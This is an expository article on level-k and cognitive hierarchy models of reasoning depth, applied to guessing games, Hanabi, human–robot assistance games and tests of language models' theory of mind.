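Suppose a large group of people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses 33.3. In the level-k model, a level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2.

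In a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, levels 0 and 1 make up about 22% and 33% of all players. A level-2 player considers only those two levels, so it believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy: expected average | Cognitive hierarchy: guess |
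|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 34.3 | 22.8 |

The level-k guesses fall towards 0, the equilibrium of this game. The cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3, the right guess for this population, whose true average is 33.5. As Camerer and colleagues point out, a player's beliefs get closer to the truth at higher levels in a cognitive hierarchy, but further from it in a level-k model.

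### What a chain of best responses saves

A solver that looks for an equilibrium or a joint optimum has to find all the players' strategies together. In a level-k or cognitive hierarchy model, the solver works up from level 0, so the other players' strategies are already known at each step. It reaches level k after k best responses, even in a cognitive hierarchy, where it can store each level's strategy and reuse it. An I-POMDP agent at level 3 with ten models at each level may have to solve 1,111 planning problems, while a level-3 player in either model has to solve three.

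Camerer and colleagues also considered players who realise that others may be at their own level. This version requires solving for an equilibrium among the players at each level, and it fitted the experimental data worse.

A hierarchy reduces the number of planning problems but doesn't make each one easy. If all players see the full state and level 0 follows a fixed rule that depends only on that state, each best response solves an MDP. If the players have private observations, each best response solves a POMDP, so finding one is PSPACE-hard in the worst case.

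These POMDPs can also be very large. In *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP*, You, Thomas and colleagues (2021) explain that the hidden state has to include everything the other agent has observed, so the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon. To avoid this growth, they use finite-state controllers, as Sonu and Doshi do for I-POMDPs, and improve one agent's controller at a time. A single run may not reach the joint optimum, so they restart from many random controllers. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) describes a later variant that uses a simulator instead of listing every possible transition.

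A cognitive hierarchy can lead to a POMDP even when everyone sees the full state, because a player doesn't know which level the other player is at. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, note that exact planning against such a mixture may be undecidable. They use the QMDP approximation, which here assumes that the other player's level will become known after the next action. In state s, a level-k player picks the action a that maximises

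Σⱼ gⱼ Qⱼ(s, a),

where the sum covers the levels j from 0 to k − 1, gⱼ is the probability that the other player is at level j, and Qⱼ(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then playing perfectly against a level-j player. The number of MDPs to solve grows only linearly with k.

The player also learns how deeply others reason. It starts with two numbers, a and b, and estimates the average level as a / b. After m rounds in which the other player acted at levels k₁ to kₘ, the estimate becomes

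(a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m).

With a = 3 and b = 2, the first estimate is 1.5. If the other player acts at levels 2, 2 and 3, the estimate rises to 10 / 5 = 2. Every new estimate changes the mixture that each level responds to, so the player has to solve the MDPs again, whereas in a level-k model it solves them only once.

Because of the QMDP approximation, a player in this framework never takes an action just to find out the other's level. Zhu and colleagues do not bound the reward lost as a result, and they leave experiments for later work. The solver also needs the other player's reward function to calculate that player's best responses. An assistant that must learn a person's goals would therefore need to track probabilities for goals as well as levels.

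### Best responses that go round in circles

A chain of best responses may never converge. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies the level-k model to repeated matching pennies, with a level-0 player who expects the opponent to repeat their last choice. Suppose both players have just shown heads and player A, as before, wants the coins to match.

| Level | Player A | Player B |
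|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Tails |
| 1 | Tails | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Heads |
| 3 | Heads | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Tails |

Level 4 is the same as level 0, and the pattern repeats every four levels. In equilibrium both players toss a fair coin, but here no level does. If level 0 tossed a fair coin, heads and tails would be equally good for level 1, and every level could toss a coin too. But if level 0 showed heads 51% of the time, the cycle would return.

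A cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 stops this cycle without reaching the equilibrium. Player A shows tails at every level from 1 up, and player B shows heads at every level from 2 up. Player A's choice beats the 56% of opponents at levels 0 and 1 and always loses to the rest.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that when there are finitely many actions, the chain must either settle on one or start repeating. They give the example of two people who each claim some items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims certain items, level 1 claims the rest, and level 2 claims the same items as level 0, so an observer can't tell a level-0 player from a level-2 player by their actions. This is a problem for Zhu and colleagues' learning rule, which needs to know the level at which the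 other player acted in each round.

Cycles can also occur when the players share a goal. Suppose two rovers want to meet, and at level 0 the first goes north and the second goes south. At level 1 each goes where it expects the other to be, so the first goes south and the second goes north. At level 2 they swap again. Two rovers at the same level never meet, however high that level is, but they meet if they are one level apart. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) notes more generally that an agent with a fixed level k may do badly when its partner isn't at level k − 1.

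Spreading a player's beliefs over several levels can help. Camerer and colleagues use a game in which many firms simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with room for a share d of them. A firm that enters earns 1 if there is room for all entrants and 0 otherwise, while a firm that stays out earns 0.5. A level-1 firm expects half of the firms to enter, so it enters only if d is above 0.5. In the level-k model, a level-2 firm does the opposite of a level-1 firm, and a level-3 firm reverses the choice again.

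In a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a level-2 firm expects 20% of the others to enter when demand d is below 0.5 and 80% when d is above it, so it enters if d is between 0.2 and 0.5 or above 0.8. Each level fills gaps left by the levels below, so total entry roughly follows demand even though the firms never communicate.

### The choice of level 0

Every higher level depends on what level 0 does. In the guessing game, a level-2 player who expects level 0 to average 75 guesses 33.3. A level-1 player who expects level 0 to average 50 makes the same guess. A player's level therefore has no clear meaning until the modeller has specified how level 0 behaves.

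The usual level-0 player picks every action with equal probability. This is often implausible, because such a player would choose an action that is terrible for everyone as often as any other. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, tried level-0 players who weigh simple features of each action, such as its worst and best possible payoffs. On 13,863 choices from ten earlier studies, a better level-0 model improved the predictions of every hierarchy model they tried, often by a large amount.

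*S Equilibrium* (2023) criticises the level-k model for deriving all its predictions from a single belief about the other players. It compares two games for which the model makes identical predictions, although the level-1 action is the best reply to a much wider range of beliefs in the first game than in the second. A player whose beliefs differ slightly from the model's is therefore more likely to take that action in the first game.

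The choice of level 0 can also lock a team into a poor convention. Camerer and colleagues analyse the stag hunt, in which each player either joins a group project or works alone. Joining yields 1 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise, while working alone always yields, say, 0.3. With two players, a level-1 player expects the other to join with probability 0.5, so joining is worth 0.5 and is the better choice. With three players, the probability that both others join is 0.25, so the level-1 player works alone.

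Players at every higher level also work alone, because that is the best response both to random players and to others who work alone. All three players earn 0.3 when they could have earned 1, and adding more levels doesn't help. Camerer and colleagues count this in the model's favour because larger groups of people do tend to end up with the worse outcome, but it is a defect for someone designing an assistant.

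A random level 0 helps designers because nobody can read a hidden meaning into its actions. Cui, Hu and colleagues relied on this in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), when they trained neural networks to play a cooperative card game. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in the right order using a limited number of hints. Since a random player's hints carry no extra message, a level-1 player can use only the facts that the hints reveal. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), which trains a similar hierarchy, traces the conventions of its higher levels to the order in which level 1 tends to give hints.

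In theory, then, two teams that start from the same level 0 should arrive at the same conventions, but training finds only approximate best responses. Cui and colleagues first trained the levels one after another for 24 hours each. At level 5, a player scored 22.8 with the level-4 partner it had trained with, but only 17.0 with level-4 partners from separate training runs. With those unfamiliar partners, it lost all its points in about a fifth of the games. Each level had adapted to accidental habits of the level below, and the next level then built on them.

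Cui and colleagues then trained all five levels at the same time, again for 24 hours. Each level now had to respond to a partner that kept changing, so it could not rely on that partner's habits. The average score with unfamiliar level-4 partners rose to 23.2. A cognitive hierarchy trained in the same way did somewhat worse than the level-k version, scoring 14.6 rather than 15.9 with a program that imitates human players. Cui and colleagues think this is because most of its training partners were still at low levels and gave unreliable hints. They got the best result with the imitation program, 16.6, by training one more player to respond to all the levels, with extra weight on the top two.

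Each level added less than the one before. Two players of the same level from one training run together scored 4.0 at level 1, 15.0 at level 2, 20.0 at level 3, 21.3 at level 4 and 22.3 at level 5. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) found that levels 3 to 5 of another Hanabi hierarchy added almost nothing to level 2 for three conventions involving the newest card.

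### When one round of best responses is enough

A few levels can also help an assistant that works with people. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, using a version of Twenty Questions. Ten people each chose words that a program had to guess by asking whether other words were relevant. One version of the program took each answer at face value, while the other assumed that the person anticipated its next question and chose answers to steer it. The second version did better, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions.

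*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, identifies a class of assistance games in which three levels are enough for an optimal plan. The hierarchy starts with a level-0 human who acts as if alone, and the three levels above that are the literal robot, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot.

In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks, and only the human knows which shape she wants. They have already placed one block on top of another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point.

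If a level-0 human wants the wide shape, she always puts her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, both places are equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. Let b be the literal robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape. When she puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, it rises only to 0.33. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it. If b is below 1/3, she ends up with the tall shape whatever she does. Her action is ambiguous, which limits how far the robot's belief can rise even if she never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, because she has no way to correct it. They show that a literal robot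 cannot become certain of a goal in one step if the action it sees is also a best action for another goal.

The pedagogic human takes the literal robot's reaction into account. She imagines that this robot usually, but not always, chooses what it thinks is best, with each action's probability proportional to e^(βV), where V is the action's expected value and β measures how reliably the robot picks the better action. With b = 0.2 and β = 1, the imagined robot puts the last block at the side with probability 0.34 if she has put hers at the side. If she has put hers on top, it wrongly puts the last block on top with probability 0.12. Her expected points are then:

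| Where she puts her block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Her best action is now to choose the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one. The pragmatic robot accounts for this, so when she puts a block at the side, its probability for the wide shape rises from 0.2 to 1. The robot puts the last block at the side too, and she gets the shape she wants.

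The robot can be completely certain only if she always chooses the action with the highest expected points. If she makes errors that follow the same kind of formula, the robot's probability for the wide shape rises to 0.95 when her own β is 10 and to 0.71 when it is 5.

### The conditions for an optimal plan

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this pair of policies is optimal under two conditions:

- **Disjoint signals:** none of the pedagogic human's best actions for one goal is also a best action for another.
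- **No cost:** after she signals, the team can still earn as much as it could have if the robot had known her goal from the start.

The proof compares the team with one in which the robot already knows the goal, which no pair of policies can outperform. Under the two conditions, the pragmatic robot learns the goal from the human's first action and nothing is lost in the meantime, so the pair does as well as the informed team for every goal. Starting from the literal robot, one best response by the human and one by the robot therefore lead to a joint optimum without any search over pairs of policies. The result holds for tasks of any length because the uncertainty is gone after the first step. For the same reason, the QMDP assumption that the agent will soon know everything is exactly right here, though it is usually too optimistic.

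In these games, the robot can infer the goal from the human's ordinary actions, so she doesn't have to name it at the start, and the two don't have to agree on a code. But they must start from the same level 0 and the same prior, and she must behave as the pragmatic robot expects. Whether people do so is disputed.

Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm checks both conditions and finds the signals in time proportional to

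|Θ| · |A^H| · |A^R|,

the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions. With ten goals and five actions each, this product is 250, compared with the coordinator's 48,828,125 possible actions per step. The algorithm also needs to know how much a fully informed team could earn for each goal, which means solving one MDP per goal.

If either condition fails, the algorithm reports this and returns no plan. The first condition always fails when there are more goals than human actions, since every goal needs its own signal. It fails in the earlier example with six items and two bell signals, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the NP-hardness of deciding which goals should share a signal. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work games with shared signals, where each action only narrows down the possible goals.

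The second condition fails in the paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where the human gives up a little on her own turn to signal that she is nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples, for a total payoff of 51. If the robot had known her preference, she could have made two staples and the robot would still have made 50 of each item, for a total of 51.04. One round of best responses still helps, but the theorem does not guarantee an optimal result.

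The signals can also disappear if the imagined literal robot is too reliable. Suppose b is 0.2 and this robot always chooses the action it thinks is best. It then completes the tall shape wherever she puts her block, so she earns 2 points if she wants the tall shape and 0 if she wants the wide one. Her choice of action doesn't affect her score, so she has no reason to signal.

Even a small chance of error by the imagined robot restores the signals, but they may be very weak. If its β is 10, a human who wants the tall shape expects to gain only about 0.0025 points by putting her block on top. She will signal reliably only if she responds to differences that small. When b is above 1/3, the literal robot already responds correctly to each signal, so this problem doesn't arise.

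## How many levels do people and language models use?

A level-k or cognitive hierarchy model describes what a player at each level would do. Economists have to estimate how many people are at each level from the choices people make in simple games, usually with money at stake.

### Guesses that fall from round to round

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 166 people play the game of guessing a fraction of the average guess. Groups of 15 to 18 played four rounds, and the winner of each round got 20 German marks, about $13. The target was half the average in three sessions, two-thirds in four and four-thirds in three.

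Nagel took 50, the average of random guesses, as the starting point. When the target is two-thirds of the average, one step of reasoning leads to 33.3 and two steps to 22.2. Guesses only clustered around these numbers, so Nagel counted anything from 30 to 37 as one step and anything from 20 to 25 as two. In the sessions with a target below the average, almost half of the first-round guesses were one or two steps from 50, and nobody guessed 0, the equilibrium. Only 6–10% of players took three or more steps.

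The guesses then fell towards 0. When the target was half the average, more than half of the fourth-round guesses were below 1. Nagel found that most people kept taking about two steps of reasoning from the previous round's average, so their guesses fell without their reasoning getting deeper. In one session, the median guess in the third round was 3.3, which is about four steps down from 50 but only two from the second-round average of 12.1. An observer who assumes the wrong starting point will therefore misjudge how deeply people reason.

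Trial and error explains the changes better than deeper reasoning does. In about 73% of cases, players who had won nothing adjusted their choices in the direction that would have helped them in the previous round.

### Average levels in different groups

Camerer and colleagues fitted their cognitive hierarchy model to 24 sets of results from guessing games, choosing for each set the average level τ that best reproduced the mean guess. The estimates of τ ranged from 0 to 4.9, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30.

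| Group | Players | Estimated average level |
|---|---|---|
| Community college students (groups of three) | 24 | 0.1 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 52 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 2.8 |
| Entrants in newspaper contests | 7,884 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 3.7 |

Many of these differences are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the chief executives runs from 0.3 to 1.8, and about half of all the intervals include 1.5. A high estimate can also reflect what players expect of each other, since a game theorist playing against other game theorists has good reason to guess low.

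In 60 games of other kinds, the median estimate was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. An average level estimated from four collections of these games predicted choices in a fifth almost as well as one fitted to the fifth itself. The model predicted choices poorly in three games where many people chose an equilibrium action that no number of steps leads to.

### A game built to encourage deep reasoning

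People might reason more deeply than the guessing game shows, because its best responses take some arithmetic and its starting point is debatable. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) removed both obstacles in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The obvious starting point is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on.

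Of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, 74% requested 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to levels 3, 2 and 1. In equilibrium, half of all requests would be for 15 or 16, but only 7% were. The students did not know in advance that they would also have to explain their choices in writing. Almost all who chose 17 to 19 described level-k reasoning. Only one described four steps. Those who requested less than 16 often said they had guessed.

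Players might have stopped at 17 because each further step lowers the guaranteed payment by another shekel. In a second version, with 53 players, every number below 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels, so steps after the first did not lower the guaranteed payment. People still rarely went past level 3, and most took fewer steps than in the first version. The table shows the share of players who chose each number and the average payoff that number would earn against a random member of the same group, calculated from those shares.

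| Number | Level | Original: share | Original: payoff | Free steps: share | Free steps: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 20.0 | 15% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 20.2 | 40% | 20.0 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 20.4 | 21% | 25.0 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 23.0 | 9% | 21.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 22.4 | 4% | 18.8 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 16.2 | 4% | 17.8 |

Level-3 players earn the most in the original game, and level-2 players earn the most in the version with free steps. In both versions, players who reason at higher levels earn less because too few others are exactly one level below them.

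### What another level is worth

Other games give similar results. In the first round of Nagel's sessions, the best guess was about 13.5 when the target was half the average and about 25 when it was two-thirds. Both are close to what two steps of reasoning from 50 would give, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

Simulations by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij suggest that the returns from extra levels of theory of mind also diminish when players meet repeatedly. In several competitive games, computer players that used one or two levels clearly outperformed opponents that used fewer, but a third level added little. The gains shrank similarly in Cui and colleagues' experiments with Hanabi.

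Modeling another player at many levels is worth the computation only if that player reasons at almost as many levels. Each further level in an I-POMDP can multiply the number of planning problems, so a designer has good reason to stop at a low level unless there is evidence that people reason at higher ones.

### Why one choice can fit several levels

Researchers infer a player's level by working out what each level would choose and finding the closest match to the player's choice. The inferred level depends on the model of reasoning they use. A guess of 22 or 23 in the two-thirds game fits level 2 in a level-k model, but level 4 or higher in a cognitive hierarchy model with an average level of 1.5.

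The same problem arises in the 11–20 game. Arad and Rubinstein fitted a cognitive hierarchy to their results and estimated an average level of 2.36. A level-4 player in this hierarchy believes that about 33% of the others are at level 2 and request 18, while 26% are at level 3 and request 17. This player gains more by undercutting the larger group and so requests 17, as a level-3 player does. The students did not mention such mixtures in their written explanations, but Arad and Rubinstein point out that a student might have had one in mind without saying so.

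A model can also fit choices well for the wrong reason. Crawford and Iriberri found that the model that best fit players' choices in hide-and-seek games included many players at levels 3 and 4. Penczynski later analysed the arguments that players gave in the same game, and found that the players did not share a starting point and that few reasoned more than two steps from their own.

Some errors in estimating levels come from the statistical method. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) note in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* that level 1 tends to be the most common estimate even for randomly generated choices. A level-1 player expects the other player's choice to be spread evenly over the range, so a small deviation from the best response reduces the expected payoff only slightly. The standard error model therefore treats larger deviations as more likely at level 1 than at other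 levels, and it classifies many stray choices as level 1.

Sequential games can separate two levels more directly. Hedden and Zhang (2002) used games with four cells, A to D. Suppose Ann and Ben receive these payoffs, depending on where the game stops:

| Cell | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

Ann can stop in A or move to B. Ben can then stop in B or move to C, where Ann can stop or move to D. If Ben only compares B with C, he moves to C, and Ann then moves to D and gets 4. If he predicts that she would move to D and leave him with 1, he stops in B, and she gets 1. Ann should move to B if she thinks Ben is short-sighted, which takes level-1 reasoning, and stop in A if she thinks he is predicting her move, which takes level 2.

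Hedden and Zhang's players found such games difficult. They tended to start by expecting a short-sighted opponent, and often chose badly against one who looked ahead. The unfamiliar format may have caused some of the difficulty, which clearer instructions and more training could reduce.

### Does each person have a level?

If a person's depth of reasoning were a stable trait, an assistant could measure it once and use the result everywhere. Georganas and colleagues tested whether it is stable by having 116 students at Ohio State University play ten games of two kinds, without learning the results between games.

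Four of the games were undercutting games. In the first, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking exactly one less than the other's number, or by picking 4 when the other picks a number above 4. Level 1 players pick 4, level 2 players pick 3, level 3 players pick 2, and players at all higher levels pick 1.

The other six were two-player guessing games with different ranges and targets. In one, the first player chooses a number from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times the second player's number. The second chooses from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the first player's number. If the first player is level-1, they expect the second to choose 600, the middle of the range, and so choose 420. If they are level-2, they expect the second to choose 1.3 × 300 = 390, and so choose 273.

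| Comparison | Students at the same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting games overall and guessing games overall | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in one undercutting game was a useful guide to their level in the next, but their level in one guessing game was almost useless for predicting their level in another. Neither students' levels nor their ranking carried over from one kind of game to the other. When two students had different levels in both kinds of game, the one with the higher level in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to have the lower level in the guessing games.

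The students also took five short tests, including ones for intelligence, memory and reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The scores mostly did not predict the students' levels. Students at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games did worse at reading emotions, but this pattern did not appear in the guessing games.

Instructions may affect how people reason as much as the game does. Only 14% of the students' guesses exactly matched the prediction for any level above 0. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had found 49% in an earlier experiment with the same type of game, but their participants first had to pass a test on finding best responses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that this preparation prompted people to reason in levels. They interpret level-k reasoning as one of several rules of thumb, with the situation influencing which one people use.

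### Incentives and opponents

Higher stakes may lead people to reason further. In one version of the guessing game, Camerer and colleagues' estimate of the average level roughly doubled when the stake rose from $1 to $4 per person per round. But only 14 people played for the higher stake, and they may have reasoned further because they expected others to think harder too.

Georganas and colleagues tested beliefs about opponents by asking each student to play against a random student, the student with the best test scores and the student with the worst. Students played at higher levels against the best scorer than against the worst in the undercutting games, but the opponent made no significant difference to their level in the guessing games.

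Someone who can reason four steps ahead should still play at level 2 against an opponent at level 1, so the level observed in a person's play may not be the highest they can manage. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) points out that researchers usually attribute shallow play to limited ability, and treats this explanation as a hypothesis to test.

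Arad and Rubinstein conclude that their students stopped at level 3 because the students did not believe others would go beyond level 2. They suggest that this belief may reflect the limits of everyday thought. Psychologists have found that most people cannot follow a sentence with four nested thoughts that alternate between two people, which corresponds to level 4. However, a player can reach level 4 in the 11–20 game without holding such a sentence in mind, by counting down from 20 and remembering only the result of the last step. It is therefore hard to explain why level 4 is rare by memory limits alone.

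### Language models: answering and acting

Some researchers have given the 11–20 game to language models. In one experiment, the models' answers differed significantly from people's and were often inconsistent, according to ARF, an advertising research organisation. These differences matter because some social scientists want to use AI systems in place of people in experiments, as Discover Magazine's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test* explains. They also matter when developers train or test assistants with simulated users, whose depth of reasoning may differ from that of real people.

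The result does not show how many levels a language model can handle. A model that requests 19 might be unable to reason further, or it might expect its opponent to request 20. The game might also have appeared in its training data. Zhang and Sarkar showed that no one can tell a level-0 player from a level-2 player in some games.

Question-based tests measure nested beliefs more directly. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye et al., 2025) has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 scenes in which two people interact in a simulated home. Each scene is presented partly in video and partly in text. In one scene, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. If Sarah was trying to help, she must have believed that David wanted the book there. The question concerns her belief about his goal, so it is level 2 for the observer.

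People answered almost perfectly, but the general-purpose models that Shi and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were unreliable. A system that combined a language model with explicit reasoning about both people's plans did significantly better. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that these errors don't show the limits of current models. Some of the errors may also have come from misreading the video.

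Even a perfect score would not show that a model can act well on nested beliefs. Sarah's behaviour depends on what she believes about the room, what she thinks David wants, and whether she means to help him. Many combinations could explain why she moved the book, so each question gives two of the three and asks for the other. An assistant in the same home would have to infer all three together, then decide whether to put the book back, ask her, or leave it alone. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked too few questions, so good reasoning does not guarantee good decisions of this kind.

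### A prior over depth

This evidence suggests that an assistant should model a person's level as a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. A reasonable starting point is a cognitive hierarchy with an average level of 1.5, which puts about 81% of people at levels 0 to 2. The distribution should also allow for choices that fit no level. Arad and Rubinstein designed their game to encourage level-based reasoning, but their best-fitting model, which included levels 0 to 3, still had an error rate of 32%.

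The assistant can then learn from the person's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues' learning rule starts from an average level of a / b, and larger values of a and b make the assistant slower to change its estimate. With a = 3 and b = 2, the first estimate is 1.5, and three actions at levels 2, 2 and 3 raise it to 2. With a = 15 and b = 10, the first estimate is still 1.5, but the same actions raise it only to 22 / 13, or about 1.7.

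A person's level in one kind of game is a poor guide to her level in another, so an assistant should move back towards its original prior when the task changes. How deeply a woman reasons while cooking with a robot is weak evidence of how deeply she will reason when they sort her tax papers. The original prior is also uncertain, because it comes mostly from people playing against strangers for money. Someone teaching a helper may think more than those players do about how the helper will interpret her actions, or may not think about it at all.

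## What happens when the assistant assumes the wrong kind of human reasoning?

Even a well-chosen prior over reasoning depth will be wrong about some people. An assistant may treat a deliberate hint as ordinary behaviour, or see a hint where the person intended none. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan worked out which mistake does more harm.

In their example, a robot watches a person walk to her destination and tries to learn whether it may cross the grass. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal human takes either route half the time, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, lowers its probability that the grass is allowed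 from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is pedagogic, lowers it to 0. If she was teaching, the literal robot is needlessly unsure. If she wasn't, the pragmatic robot may be certain of something false, and later evidence can't correct it because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

### Reading too much into an action

Milli and Dragan prove that reading too much into an action is the worse mistake in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the four pairings are:

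1. pedagogic human, pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pragmatic robot

The proof changes one player at a time. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot improve the result. If the human then stops teaching, the result still cannot improve, because she chose her teaching policy to do at least as well with a literal robot as not teaching would. Finally, the literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so bringing back the pragmatic robot cannot help either. The proof holds even if the human makes mistakes, as long as teaching does no worse than acting as if she were alone.

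The same argument works for any two neighbouring steps of the hierarchy. It does not cover larger errors, because a human who has adapted to a very sophisticated robot may do badly with a simple one.

Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people for an earlier study. Each person moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points as well. This second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles. The robot had to guess the reward function from the path.

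As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were not teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better with the people who were teaching, although the difference was not significant.

The pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot in simulations where the human followed the pedagogic model exactly, so real teachers must depart from that model. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were not teaching better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal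 one at 90% accuracy, so this explains only part of why it did not do so with real teachers. They must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

A better model of behaviour did not solve the problem. An even mixture of literal and pedagogic choices predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the pragmatic robot inferred their rewards no more accurately with it. Milli and Dragan give an example in which the model that predicts better infers worse. In kitchen terms, suppose a woman wants tea on three mornings and coffee on six:

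| | Opens left cupboard | Fills kettle | Opens right cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea mornings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee mornings | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In an accurate model, she starts with the kettle a third of the time, whichever drink she wants. If the robot's prior is even, the probability of coffee stays at 50% after she fills the kettle. In an inaccurate model, she starts with the kettle on two-thirds of coffee mornings. Her actions are a quarter as probable overall under this model, but it raises the probability of coffee to 67% after she fills the kettle, which is correct for these nine mornings. This happens because the robot's even prior is also wrong, and the two errors cancel. With the right prior, the accurate model would also give 67%.

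### Control and results

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, "regardless of modeling accuracy", which gives her more control over the outcome. They did not test this with literal humans or real people, but their block game is simple enough to check the claim by hand. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

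Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the wide shape, and that this matches how often people want it. As before, the literal robot then completes the tall shape whatever the human does. The pragmatic robot always puts its block at the side, so her block alone decides the shape. If every player except the literal human picks what it considers best, and she chooses at random between equally good places, the expected points are:

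| Pairing | Human wants wide | Human wants tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, but Lazarski and Fisac are also right about control, because only the pragmatic robot lets the human get either shape. The two claims are compatible because a literal human who wants the tall shape doesn't know that her choice matters. Half the time she puts her block at the side and gets the wide shape instead.

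In this game, the pragmatic robot scores higher on average than the literal robot if more than half of its users are pedagogic. If 70% are, as in Milli and Dragan's teaching group, the pragmatic robot averages 1.76 points and the literal robot 1.6. If the prior for the wide shape is above 1/3, the two robots behave identically. The argument for control is stronger when people use the same robot every day and can learn how it responds, but neither paper tests this.

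### Mistaking a limit for a preference

People also plan imperfectly in ways unrelated to teaching. Researchers usually model this with Boltzmann rationality, the exponential rule for noisy choices used in the block game, which makes worse options less likely. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a robot that knows which kind of irrationality a simulated human has with one that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

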